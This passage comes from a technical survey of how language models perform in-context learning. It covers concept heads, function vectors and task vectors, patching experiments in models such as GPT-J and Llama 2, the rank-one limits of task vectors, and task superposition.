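The output language thus reaches the last position before the word does, and in the middle layers a patch can change one without the other. This still leaves open whether the model represents the word itself independently of language. If it does, the vector for a word is roughly a sum of two parts, and averaging over n languages preserves the first:

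> (1/n) Σᵢ (meaning + languageᵢ) = meaning + average of the language parts

Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for the same word across prompts in several languages and inserted the result in place of the word to be translated. Translation improved, which suggests that meaning and language are not entangled, since the model could not have used the average if they were. Averaging over several prompts with the same pair of languages brought no such gain, so the improvement did not come only from reducing noise. The result held in several other models, including Llama 2 70B.

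These patches replaced the whole residual stream. Feucht and colleagues repeated the experiment, patching only the outputs of concept heads. They took these outputs from a prompt that translates the Spanish "niño" into Italian and inserted them into a prompt that translates a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child", so the patch changed the word's meaning without changing the output language. In Llama-2-7b, the effect was strongest when about 80 heads were patched. The scoring was lenient, since an answer counted if it contained, or was contained in, any accepted translation.

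They then patched *function vector heads* (FV heads), whose outputs represent the task shown in the demonstrations, from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one. Llama-2-7b still translated the same word, but into English instead of Russian. Patching concept heads, by contrast, changes the word but not the output language.

The contrast is less complete than that sentence suggests. Patching FV heads from the Spanish–Italian prompt into the Japanese–Chinese one did not switch the output to Italian. Concept patching was also least effective for French–English into German–Russian, the combination for which FV patching worked best. The only clear language switch was to English, which may be the model's default. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) disabled heads that convey the target language in Gemma 3 12B. The model lost its ability to write in other languages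 but still produced English when English was the target. The FV patch may therefore have only weakened the signal for Russian, so a switch to Italian would have been more convincing.

Other results from Lasnier and colleagues make it more plausible that separate heads convey the language. They averaged head outputs over many translated sentences and added these averages while the model processed a prompt with no instructions or demonstrations. With about 1% of the heads for the target language and 1% for preserving meaning, the translations were about as good as those from explicit instructions, including translations into languages other than English. The two groups of heads overlapped little. Both convey parts of the task and do not correspond to concept heads, because an average over many sentences cannot contain the meaning of the particular sentence the model is about to translate.

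In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept copying score is also the top FV head by a large margin, and the two scores have a weak positive correlation in all four models. Disabling FV heads also damages translation, synonyms and antonyms, presumably because a model needs both the word and the task to answer. Ablation alone would therefore make the two groups of heads look alike, so the evidence for separating them comes from patching. Since the top head belongs to both groups, the difference between the two patches must come mainly from the other heads, and it remains unclear what the top head does.

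The distinction also matters for the hypothesis that induction produces most in-context learning. Feucht and colleagues cite work by Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt in which FV heads matter more for few-shot learning than token induction heads do. They suggest this is because verbatim copying is of little use in most few-shot tasks.

### Is this still copying?

Like a literal induction head, a concept head attends to an earlier item and adds information about it to the current position, but it adds the item's meaning rather than its token. The two prompts contain "niño" but not the Chinese word for "child", and the patched heads carry the meaning of "niño". If no word with that meaning were in the context, the heads would have nothing to copy. In this sense concept induction is still copying, and it extends the pattern-completion account to answers none of whose tokens appear in the context.

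However, the copied meaning can include things the prompt never states. In the pronoun task, models sometimes choose the pronoun that training associates with an occupation, regardless of the pronoun in the passage. Trinley and colleagues found that this stereotype and the pronoun given in the text occupy overlapping parts of the model's activations, and they conclude that the concept route carries both. The word "technician" must be in the context, but some of the information the heads retrieve with it may come from the model's weights.

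What concept heads copy also has an internal structure that later layers could use. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested analogies such as

> Athens − Greece + China ≈ Beijing

on vectors from Llama-2-7b. They counted an answer as correct if the nearest vector among the words in the task was the right one. With raw hidden states, accuracy reached 47%. After they had passed the vectors through the concept lens, it reached 80%. For capital cities, the arithmetic did about as well as the model itself did when given five demonstrations. A lens built from token heads worked better for changes of spelling, such as from "code" to "coding".

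No single vector d can turn every word into its opposite by addition. The same d would have to work in both directions, so d = possible − impossible and also d = impossible − possible = −d, which is true only when d is zero. The model must therefore use some other operation to get from "big" to "small" in the prompt "hot → cold, up → down, big →".

Concept heads could still help produce antonyms. The model forms its answer at the last arrow, so information about "big" has to move there from the previous position, and in the vocabulary-list experiments, removing concept heads made the model worse at antonyms. FV heads could convey that the task is to give an opposite, but neither step converts "big" into "small". In a summary of the arithmetic study, Feucht, Wallace and Bau speculate that the MLPs in later layers have learned to operate on what concept heads deliver. They point to earlier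 work on GPT-2 Medium in which late MLPs produced a vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". A similar mechanism, though not the addition of a fixed vector, might turn "big" into "small".

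## Function vectors and task vectors: a demonstrated task held in one vector

If later layers turn "big" into "small" in the prompt "hot → cold, up → down, big →", they need a signal that the task is to give an opposite, because in other prompts the same layers must translate "big" or capitalize it. Two groups independently extracted such a signal as a single vector. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, summed the outputs of a few attention heads into a *function vector*. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, took a whole hidden state from the middle of the network and called it a *task vector*. Inserting either vector lets a model perform the task on a prompt with no demonstrations.

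### Extracting a function vector

In a crude first test, Todd and colleagues took GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and averaged its residual stream at the last position over many antonym prompts. They then added this average to the stream of a new prompt that contained one word and no demonstrations. When they added it at layer 12, the model gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time. The average therefore contains the task in some form, along with much other information.

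To isolate the task, they looked for the heads that bring it to the last position. For antonyms, the procedure runs as follows:

1. *Collect prompts.* Write 100 prompts, each with ten antonym pairs and a query, and keep to prompts that the model answers correctly.
2. *Average each head.* For every head h, compute its mean output at the last position over the n prompts p for task t:

> āₕ(t) = (1/n) Σ aₕ(p)

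3. *Break the task.* Shuffle the outputs among the demonstrations, as in "hot → down, up → cold, big →". The words and the layout stay the same, but the pairs are no longer opposites.
4. *Patch one head at a time.* Run the model on the shuffled prompt, replace the output of head h with its antonym average, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises:

> indirect effect of h = P("small", head h patched) − P("small", no patch)

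5. *Select and sum.* Average the indirect effect over 25 shuffled prompts per task and over all tasks. Keep the heads with the highest averages and add up their antonym outputs:

> function vector for t = Σ āₕ(t), over the selected heads h

Suppose "small" has a probability of 0.20 on the shuffled prompt and 0.25 once the head's antonym average is in place. The indirect effect is then 0.05, close to the average of 0.053 for the most influential head in GPT-J.

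The averaging in step 2 removes most of the information specific to "big" from a head's output. The average still contains information about the task, but also anything the head outputs on almost any text. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) therefore proposes a variant that subtracts a head's usual output from its task average and builds the vector from the difference.

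GPT-J has 448 heads, and Todd and colleagues kept ten, because accuracy on most tasks levelled off at about that number. In the largest model, Llama 2 70B, they kept 100 out of 5,120. They used the same heads for every task, so the antonym vector and the vector for capital cities differ only in what those heads output. They chose the heads on tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt, so a head could not score well just by copying. These FV heads attend mainly to the outputs in the demonstrations, such as "cold" and "down". Three of the ten in GPT-J also score fairly high on prefix matching, the test for induction heads.

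### Adding the vector to other prompts

To test a function vector, the experimenters add it to the residual stream at the last position, about a third of the way through the network. The main tests covered six tasks: antonyms, capitalization, capital cities, translation into French, past tenses and plurals. The average accuracies before and after adding the vector were:

| Model | No demonstrations | Shuffled demonstrations |
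|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5% → 57.5% | 39.1% → 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% → 57.1% | 32.5% → 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% → 83.8% | 52.3% → 96.5% |

These figures count only queries that the model answers correctly after ten ordinary demonstrations, so GPT-J's 57.5% means that the vector restored a little over half of the model's few-shot ability on these tasks. Including the other queries barely changed GPT-J's results.

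Accuracy is higher on shuffled prompts, probably because they already show the format and the kind of word to give, so the vector only has to supply the relation. Adding the average residual stream, a cruder method, also did fairly well on these prompts, at 79.5%, but reached only 9.5% without demonstrations. Selecting heads therefore helps most when the prompt has no demonstrations.

Results vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In one comparison on GPT-J without demonstrations, the vector for capital cities reached 83.2%, the antonym vector 48.2% and the past-tense vector 19.7%. On 34 further tasks, the average was 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B. For a few tasks, including synonyms and sentiment, the vector had hardly any effect in GPT-J.

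A vector that worked only in the question-and-answer layout of the original prompts might represent the layout as much as the task. Todd and colleagues tried 20 other layouts, and average accuracy without demonstrations was 40.0%, against 6.2% for GPT-J alone. They also put query words into ordinary sentences and checked whether the right antonym appeared within the next five tokens:

| Sentence to complete | GPT-J | With antonym vector |
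|---|---|---|
| The word "x", means | 1.5% | 55.2% |
| When I think of x, I usually | 0.0% | 61.1% |
| The word x can be understood as a synonym for | 2.4% | 52.7% |

The last sentence explicitly calls for a synonym, but with the vector in place GPT-J wrote that "injure" can be understood as a synonym for "heal". With the French vector, GPT-J sometimes kept writing in French after translating the one word, although the demonstrations had contained only single words.

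The method depends on finding a few heads with large effects, and for some tasks there may be none. Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, found that in a chat version of Llama 2, function vectors worked well for precise tasks such as antonyms but poorly for broad changes such as making toxic text inoffensive. The top 20 heads had a low total indirect effect for the tasks where the vectors failed.

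### A trigger for later layers

A function vector could raise the probability of certain answers directly, or it could trigger a computation in later layers that finds the answer. Antonyms are evidence for the second explanation. The previous section showed that adding a fixed vector cannot by itself turn every word into its opposite. The antonym function vector is fixed, yet it produces opposites in both directions, so something nonlinear must happen after it is added to the residual stream.

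The same argument applies to longer cycles. If adding a vector v moved each day of the week to the next, adding it seven times would return to the starting day, which is possible only if v = 0. But with a function vector for "next item", GPT-J outputs "Monday" for "Sunday", "January" for "December" and "a" for "z". Without it, the model repeats these three inputs.

Function vectors have their largest effect when added in early and middle layers, and the effect drops to almost nothing about two thirds of the way through the model. The drop is sharpest in the largest models. This suggests that function vectors don't spell out the answer, since a vector that did should still work when added just before the model computes its logits. The late-layer vectors that turn "Poland" into "Warsaw" in GPT-2 Medium show the reverse pattern, with little effect in early layers. They seem to carry out a task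 rather than start it as function vectors do.

Researchers can also decode a function vector by converting it into token probabilities as if it were the model's final state. The capital-city vector gives "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the plural vector gives plural nouns. The antonym vector gives words that suggest reversal, such as "counterpart" and "negate", but the French vector gives meaningless fragments.

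To find out whether these words explain the effect, Todd and colleagues constructed new vectors that decode to the same probabilities as the original. One version matched only the top 100 tokens, and another matched all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. They then used the new vectors in GPT-J without demonstrations:

| Task | Original vector | Top 100 tokens matched | All tokens matched |
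|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Plurals | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |
| Capital cities | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |

Matching only the top words clearly does not produce a working antonym vector. The last column is harder to interpret. GPT-J's vectors have 4,096 numbers, and a vector that must match 50,000 probabilities can vary little, so the procedure may have recovered much of the original vector for antonyms and French. That would not explain why performance on capital cities got worse when more tokens were matched.

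Individual queries give more direct evidence. When the query was "South Africa", adding the capital-city vector raised the log probability of "Pret", the start of "Pretoria", by 4.7. It raised that of "London", one of the vector's top decoded words, by only 1.3. The vector is the same for every country, so "Pretoria" must come from what the model does with the vector and the query together. These experiments do not identify which later components combine the two.

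### Arithmetic on tasks

If function vectors represent tasks, it may be possible to combine them. Todd and colleagues used lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". One task was to copy the first item ("Italy"), another to give the capital of the first item ("Rome"), and a third to copy the last item ("France"). From these three vectors they calculated a fourth, for the capital of the last item ("Paris"):

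> last-capital = last-copy + first-capital − first-copy

This works if each vector is roughly the sum of one part that selects an item and another that transforms it. The "first" and "copy" parts then cancel, leaving "last" and "capital".

They applied the same formula to eight transformations and compared the calculated vector with one extracted from demonstrations of the combined task. Here they counted all queries, including those that the model gets wrong after ten demonstrations. Some of the results were:

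| Task on the last item | Model | Ten demonstrations | Extracted vector | Calculated vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | GPT-J | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Capital city | Llama 2 13B | 86% | 73% | 37% |
| Capital city | Llama 2 70B | 81% | 91% | 94% |
| Antonym | GPT-J | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| Antonym | Llama 2 70B | 67% | 43% | 47% |
| English to French | GPT-J | 45% | 16% | 6% |
| English to French | Llama 2 70B | 84% | 13% | 17% |

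In GPT-J, the calculated vector for capital cities did better than ten demonstrations. The same calculation in Llama 2 13B gave a vector about half as good as the extracted one. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the calculated vector did at least as well as the extracted one on all eight tasks. Both vectors failed at French translation even in that model, so the arithmetic was not the problem there.

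All eight tests replace "first" with "last" and keep the transformation the same. They support Todd and colleagues' explanation of the successes, which is that selecting a word and transforming it are separable, but they do not show that arbitrary tasks can be added together, for example to translate a word and then give its opposite.

### Compressing the demonstrations into a task vector

Hendel and colleagues started from a more theoretical question. Standard machine learning uses a training set to choose the parameters of a function and then applies the function to new inputs. They asked whether in-context learning separates in the same way:

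> T(S, x) = f(x; θ), with θ = A(S)

T(S, x) is the transformer's answer to the query x after the demonstrations S. In this account, the early layers compute A, which compresses the demonstrations into a vector θ. The later layers compute f, which applies the rule in θ to the query without using the demonstrations again. A nearest-neighbour method would not fit this form, because it compares the query with each stored example.

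An ordinary run of the model cannot test this. The early layers can see the query, so θ might depend on it, and the later layers can still attend to the demonstrations. The experiment removes both possibilities:

1. Give the model demonstrations and a dummy query, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →". Save the residual stream at the last arrow after layer L. This is the task vector θ.
2. Run the model on the real query alone, "Corn →", and replace the stream at the arrow after layer L with θ.
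3. Check whether the model answers "Yellow".

Hendel and colleagues tried this on 18 tasks with single-token answers, in seven models from the LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia families. They chose the layer L for each model on separate data, and the best layer was always in the middle part of the network. The models kept about 80–90% of their normal few-shot accuracy with task vectors, but reached only 10–20% with neither demonstrations nor a vector.

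For antonyms, LLaMA 13B scored 19% with the query alone, 74% with the task vector and 80% with demonstrations. In LLaMA 7B, the task vector did slightly better than demonstrations. The task vector did much worse than demonstrations on some other tasks, such as English-to-Spanish translation, where the smallest Pythia model scored 76% with demonstrations and 26% with the task vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that task vectors do worst on tasks that require a mapping in both directions.

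In fuzzy induction, a head takes a weighted average over the demonstrations, favouring those that resemble the query. A vector computed with "Plum" cannot give extra weight to demonstrations that resemble "Corn", and the second run contains no demonstrations to compare. Most of the accuracy on these simple tasks therefore does not require matching the real query with particular demonstrations. An intact model may still do such matching, which could account for some of the accuracy that task vectors lose.

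Another experiment set the vector against the demonstrations. The prompt demonstrated one task while the experimenters inserted the vector for a different one:

| Task in the demonstrations | Task in the inserted vector | Accuracy on the demonstrated task, no vector | Accuracy on the vector's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Uppercase | 92% | 77% |
| Last item of a list | First item | 95% | 78% |
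| Past tense | Form ending in "-ing" | 96% | 95% |

The models mostly performed the vector's task, even though the later layers could have attended to the demonstrations. However, the test favors the vector, because inserting it erases everything the demonstrations had contributed to the last position by layer L. After that, they can influence the answer only through later attention. The result suggests that the demonstrations have most of their effect by layer L, at least for these three pairs of tasks.

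Vectors for the same task were also similar to one another. Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors per task in LLaMA 7B from different demonstrations and dummy queries, and the vectors clustered by task. In LLaMA 13B, some vectors decoded to words describing the task. The French-to-English vector gave "English" and "translate", although neither word was in the prompt. In Pythia 12B, the vector for the same task decoded mainly to single letters and common words such as "in" and "and", so a task vector can work without decoding to a description of its task.

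Hendel and colleagues use the term "learning algorithm" for A, but they did not observe a learning procedure, and they say that they do not explain how the model forms the vector or uses it. The early layers might recognize a familiar task, combine information from the demonstrations, or search through candidate rules and keep the best one, and any of these could produce the same vector.

### How the two vectors differ

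Later papers often treat the two as versions of one idea. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026), for instance, introduces task vectors as a concurrent study to function vectors. Both are activations that induce a task, but researchers obtain and use them differently:

| | Function vector | Task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Outputs of selected attention heads, from several layers | Whole residual stream at one layer |
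| Prompts | Average over about 100 | A single prompt with a dummy query |
| What researchers select | Heads, by their indirect effect | Layer, by accuracy |
| Insertion | Added to the existing stream | Replaces the existing stream |

A task vector is a state the model reached while processing a prompt. It contains everything in the residual stream at one position, including MLP outputs and possibly traces of the dummy query. A function vector never occurs in a normal run, because it combines outputs that heads in different layers add at different points. It omits most of the stream and is averaged over prompts, which removes the details of individual words.

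Adding and replacing also affect the query differently. Adding a function vector keeps whatever the last position already holds about "big", while replacing the stream removes it, so later layers have to fetch the query again from the preceding position. For these reasons, and because the tasks and scoring differ, comparing 57.5% with 80–90% does not show which vector represents tasks better.

Ilharco and colleagues originally coined "task vector" for the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning on a task, and Hendel and colleagues knowingly reused the term. *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes the two by where the learning takes place. A change in weights lasts, while a function vector in the activations is a temporary product of the context.

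### Written instructions and demonstrations

A prompt can also state the task, as in "Give the opposite of this word: big". If a model has a single internal representation of "antonym", instructions and demonstrations should both activate it.

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* by extracting function vectors from instructions. They had a large model write instructions for about 50 of the tasks Todd and colleagues had used, and kept the five instructions that worked best for each model and task. Instructions have no labels to shuffle, so they replaced the shuffled prompts with random tokens, unrelated Wikipedia passages, or instructions for another task. The rest of the procedure stayed the same. Adding the resulting vectors to prompts with neither instructions nor demonstrations raised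 accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

The two kinds of vector came mostly from different heads. Of the 20 most influential heads for each, seven overlapped in the Llama-3.2-3B models and four in the Llama-3.1-8B models, still far more than the average of less than one expected by chance. The top heads for demonstrations also had average effects two to five times as large as those for instructions, which suggests that the models use more heads to interpret an instruction.

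Davidson and colleagues then took the heads they had found with instructions and built a vector from those heads' outputs on demonstrations. They also built one from the demonstration heads' outputs on instructions. Both mixed vectors did worse than the normal ones, but the first usually did better than the second. The instruction heads thus play a minor part in learning from demonstrations, while the demonstration heads are less useful for instructions.

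Adding both vectors usually improved accuracy further, as expected if they carry different information. But in some models, adding one of them twice did about as well, so part of the gain came from the stronger intervention.

Training after the initial language-modelling stage affects the two kinds of vector differently. OLMo 2's developers released versions from successive stages of training, and demonstration vectors worked in all of them. Instruction vectors improved after the model was trained on example responses, and again after training on human preferences. Instruction vectors from fully trained models also improved the accuracy of several base models, so those base models could evidently perform the task once they had the vector, even though they were worse at deriving one from an instruction.

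Davidson and colleagues conclude that instructions and demonstrations do not produce a common function-vector representation, though they add that another method might still find a common representation. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, later found shared components by searching for heads by the words they decode to instead of by their effect. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one head's output decodes to words such as "opposite" and "reverse" both for "The antonym of push is" and for a list of antonym pairs. Yang and colleagues call these *lexical task heads* and distinguish them from FV heads. On average over 17 tasks, 73% of the lexical task heads were common to instructions and demonstrations.

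That percentage depends on a lenient definition. A head qualifies if, in at least 10% of the prompts, one of its top ten decoded words is on a list of words for the task. Patching provides stronger evidence. Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs over one kind of prompt, scaled them up, and inserted them into a bare query such as "Japan:". Outputs from instructions and from demonstrations improved accuracy by similar amounts, but outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not. Depending on the task, the heads accounted for between 10% and 90% of performance, so they are only part of the mechanism.

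The findings of Davidson and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues are compatible because a model can represent the same task in more than one way. FV heads depend largely on how the prompt presents the task, while lexical task heads respond more to the task itself.

The lexical heads also give some idea of the later computation that function vectors left unexplained. Yang and colleagues identified *retrieval heads*, whose outputs decode to the answer, such as "Tokyo", rather than the task. When they strengthened the lexical heads, more retrieval heads produced the correct answer. Having more demonstrations was also associated with more retrieval heads producing the correct answer. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the number of active lexical heads or with the strength of their outputs. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) finds that demonstrations also improve one another's contribution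 to a function vector, mainly by changing where heads attend.

Demonstrations can activate more than one task at once. In the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the intended task is to name the maker, which is Dodge. But North Korea is both the missile's maker and a country, and the model answers "America". Ambiguous examples of this kind weakened the lexical heads for the maker and strengthened those for the country. Two candidate tasks therefore compete inside the network, which is one part of inner search. Yang and colleagues measured only how strongly each task was active, and did not look for a step that scores the candidates against an objective.

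## How task vectors form and which tasks they cannot carry

Hendel and colleagues proposed that a model compresses its demonstrations into a task vector, but did not explain how. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrations in the prompt, and that later layers use it as if it were a single demonstration. They call this the *linear combination conjecture*. A task vector would then be a blended example instead of a rule, so it could not convey tasks that require more than one example.

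### Merging the demonstrations into one

Dong and colleagues study simplified transformers whose attention leaves out the exponential. Inputs and outputs are vectors, and the task is an unknown matrix W, so that y = Wx. From n demonstrations, one such attention layer can estimate W as

> W′ = (1/n) (y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ)

This is also what one step of gradient descent would give, as a later section explains. Applied to a query x, the estimate predicts

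> W′x = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ · x) yᵢ

Each demonstrated output counts in proportion to the similarity between its input and the query, much as in fuzzy induction. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. A single product yᵢxᵢᵀ has rank one, and a sum of several can have a higher rank.

Now merge the demonstrations first, with weights βᵢ, into one input x̄ = Σ βᵢxᵢ and one output ȳ = Σ βᵢyᵢ. The estimate becomes ȳx̄ᵀ, which has rank one however many demonstrations went into it. With two demonstrations,

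> ȳx̄ᵀ = β₁² y₁x₁ᵀ + β₂² y₂x₂ᵀ + β₁β₂ (y₁x₂ᵀ + y₂x₁ᵀ)

Only the first two terms are useful; the bracket pairs each input with the other demonstration's output. The prediction for any query x is ȳ times the number x̄ · x, so the query can change the prediction's size and sign but not its direction.

When the prompts contain an arrow between each input and output, training can settle on a solution in which the first layer joins each input to its output and writes a weighted sum of all the demonstrations at each arrow. Small trained models had weights with this structure, and a task vector taken from them performed about as well as one real demonstration. Models trained without arrows reached the same error, so the sums did not improve ordinary predictions. According to the theory, the sums become useful when training randomly drops tokens, because they serve as backup copies.

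The evidence from large language models is less direct. The last arrow draws on all the demonstrated outputs just before the layer where inserting a task vector works best, and late demonstrations influence the vector more than early ones, as the theory predicts. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* finds that each demonstration adds a small task signal, that these signals sum to approximately the model's representation of the task, and that clearer examples get more weight. This supports the weighted sum, but not the claim that later layers use the sum as a demonstration.

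The 2026 published version of the paper renames the conjecture "Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations" and describes the vector as distilled from the original demonstrations. The new name fits the results better, because if the vector acts as a single demonstration, it is a much better one than a typical example from the prompt. In Llama-13B, a task vector without demonstrations reached 86% on algorithmic tasks and 85% on linguistic ones, while one real demonstration reached 74% and 56%.

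### Tasks that run in both directions

Dong and colleagues tested the rank-one limit with what they call bijection tasks, which combine a task with its inverse. For example, a prompt might read "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", where the answer is "d". Each query has one right answer, but the model has to work out which direction applies.

For a pair of non-zero vectors x and y, such a task requires Wx = y and Wy = x. They prove that a matrix of rank one can do this only if y = x or y = −x. Any rank-one matrix has the form W = abᵀ, and the proof takes four steps:

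1. Applying W twice to x returns x, so x = a(bᵀa)(bᵀx).
2. Multiplying both sides by bᵀ gives bᵀx = (bᵀa)²(bᵀx).
3. The number bᵀx is not zero, because otherwise y = Wx would be zero. Hence bᵀa is 1 or −1.
4. Step 1 then becomes x = ±a(bᵀx) = ±Wx = ±y.

The matrix xxᵀ/|x|² maps x to itself, and its negative maps x to −x. A task vector should therefore be able to encode copying, and also antonyms if the model represents opposites as opposite vectors.

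The experiments used Llama-7B with ten demonstrations. The one-way figures are for the direction named first:

| Task | One-way, few-shot | One-way, task vector | Two-way, few-shot | Two-way, task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 100% | 91% | 100% | 55% |
| English to French | 83% | 84% | 54% | 35% |
| English to Italian | 84% | 78% | 70% | 47% |
| Present tense to "-ing" form | 99% | 95% | 80% | 41% |
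| Present to past tense | 98% | 91% | 52% | 33% |
| Singular to plural | 88% | 78% | 76% | 51% |

The exceptions also matched the predictions. Task vectors reached 98% on copying and 73% on antonyms, compared with 100% and 83% for few-shot prompting. These results do not establish that the model represents "happy" and "sad" as opposite vectors, which the theory requires.

Uppercase and lowercase give the clearest result because few-shot prompting makes no errors there. On the other tasks in the table, prompting also does much worse when the directions are mixed, so part of the difficulty does not come from task vectors.

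However, the rank-one formula rules out too much if taken literally. If every prediction were a multiple of the same ȳ, a task vector could not produce 26 different capital letters, yet it gets 91% of them right. Even in the two-way version, it usually produces the right letter and gets only the case wrong. So later layers must do more than multiply the query by a merged example, as the function vector experiments suggested. The proof also requires exact equality, while a language model only has to give the right token the highest score.

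A simpler explanation for the 55% accuracy is that a vector taken from a prompt whose last query is a lowercase letter may represent "write a capital", which is wrong for half the test queries. Task vectors failed where the rank argument predicted they would, but these accuracies do not show that rank is the reason.

If one merged demonstration is too little, several might do better. Dong and colleagues built few-shot prompts and inserted a task vector at every arrow, each taken from a separate set of ten demonstrations. On the two-way tasks, Llama-13B scored:

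| Demonstrations in the prompt | No vector | Vector at the last arrow | Vector at every arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 60.4% | 61.8% |
| 2 | 56.5% | 62.4% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 62.2% | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| 4 | 67.2% | 70.4% | 72.5% |

The extra vectors add between 1.3 and 2.1 percentage points. Over all types of task, the score with four demonstrations rises from 84.7% to 85.6%. These small gains weakly support the rank explanation, although the real demonstrations in the prompt may already supply much of what a single vector lacks.

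### Several tasks at once

In a two-way prompt, the query determines which of two tasks applies. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, studied prompts in which nothing determines the task. They mixed addition demonstrations with answers in digits, English, French and Spanish, 20 of each, and then asked for 91 + 83. Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of about 52%, 13%, 11% and 22%. They call this *task superposition*, and they also found it in GPT-3.5 and Qwen-1.5 72B.

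Llama preferred digits and Qwen preferred English, although matching the proportions in the demonstrations would give each answer 25%. Within the Qwen family, larger models generally included answers from more tasks among their most likely outputs and matched the prompt's proportions more closely. The mixing ends quickly because the model tends to continue with one task after writing the first token of an answer.

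A model can split its probability between two tasks even if it never saw them mixed in one prompt during training. Xiong and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model to pick out one of eight characters, using only prompts that each demonstrated a single task. When they then gave it prompts in which half the demonstrations picked out the second character and half the sixth, the model gave each answer a probability of roughly 50%.

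Task vectors from mixed prompts also seem to be mixtures. In Llama-3 8B, vectors from prompts with two tasks lay roughly on the line between the vectors for each task alone. The plot has only two dimensions, chosen to separate the tasks, so it could hide differences in other directions. Inserting a blend is a better test:

> blended vector = λ · (vector for task 1) + (1 − λ) · (vector for task 2)

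Averaging the task vectors made both answers likely, but it gave irrelevant answers more probability than a mixed prompt did, and the balance between the tasks followed λ less closely. For translation into German and Italian, irrelevant answers received a large share of the probability, although the two correct answers usually remained the most likely. Averaging task vectors therefore reproduces only part of the effect of a mixed prompt.

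Superposition could come from something close to an internal search, in which the model scores candidate tasks against the demonstrations. Xiong and colleagues prove that a seven-layer transformer can run every task it knows on each demonstration, compare the results with the given answers, and weight its final prediction by how often each task fits. The proof shows that suitable network weights exist, but not that training finds them. A plain weighted sum of the demonstrations would also mix the tasks, without scoring them.

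### Task vectors in models trained from scratch

A pre-trained model already has its task vectors, so it is hard to tell what made them form. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on tasks such as linear regression. Each prompt had its own hidden weights w, and the model had to predict y = w · x for a new x after seeing up to 63 examples.

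A three-layer model formed task vectors without any special encouragement. When the hidden state at a demonstrated output was inserted at a placeholder token in front of a lone query, the model's squared error was about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for guessing. Ordinary in-context learning did somewhat better. The vectors were noisy, and this result relied on 50 prompts for the same task. With only one prompt, the error was no better than chance.

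Small changes were enough to make the vectors weak or undetectable:

- *Prompt format.* With an arrow between input and output, none of four extraction methods found a usable vector.
- *Depth.* In the three-layer model the vector was in the second layer. With five or six layers, no single layer consistently held one.
- *Width.* Wider models had weaker vectors for regression, perhaps because they could compute the solution directly without storing the task. For a task in modular arithmetic, wider models had clearer vectors.
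- *Length.* Vectors were most distinct just before extra examples stopped reducing the error, and then tended to disperse.

The first result is in tension with the linear combination conjecture, whose theory says that task vectors form at the arrows. However, the two studies used different models. Dong and colleagues used models with simplified attention, in which the arrows could draw on the whole prompt, including what came after them. Yang, Lin and colleagues suggest that large models summarize the task at the arrow because they learned what an arrow means from ordinary text, which a model trained only on regression cannot do.

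In eight-layer models, inserted vectors did little better than guessing, yet the models still learned the tasks in context. In-context learning therefore does not require a strong task vector at one location. Task information may be spread over several layers, or later layers may be unable to use it without the rest of the prompt. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that a small transformer learned to encode and decode tasks at the same time, so a vector's usefulness probably depends on both.

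To make the vectors form, Yang, Lin and colleagues added a second term to the training loss:

> loss = error with the demonstrations + error with only the query and the inserted vector

They chose the layer for the vector in advance. When it was a middle or late layer, the inserted vector worked nearly as well as the full prompt, and ordinary in-context learning worked about as well as before. The models also performed better when the task changed partway through a prompt. But a model trained this way on linear regression was less robust to changes in the scale of the numbers. The results with the added term show that a network can route a task through one vector with little loss in performance, though the unmodified deep models often did not do so.

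### How much one vector accounts for

Accuracy is a coarse way to compare a task vector with a full prompt. Suppose the prompt gives two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the vector gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Both methods choose the same label, but they are far from equally confident. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose to compare the whole distribution over labels:

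> d = average over queries of Σ P(label | full prompt) · ln [P(label | full prompt) / P(label | vector)]

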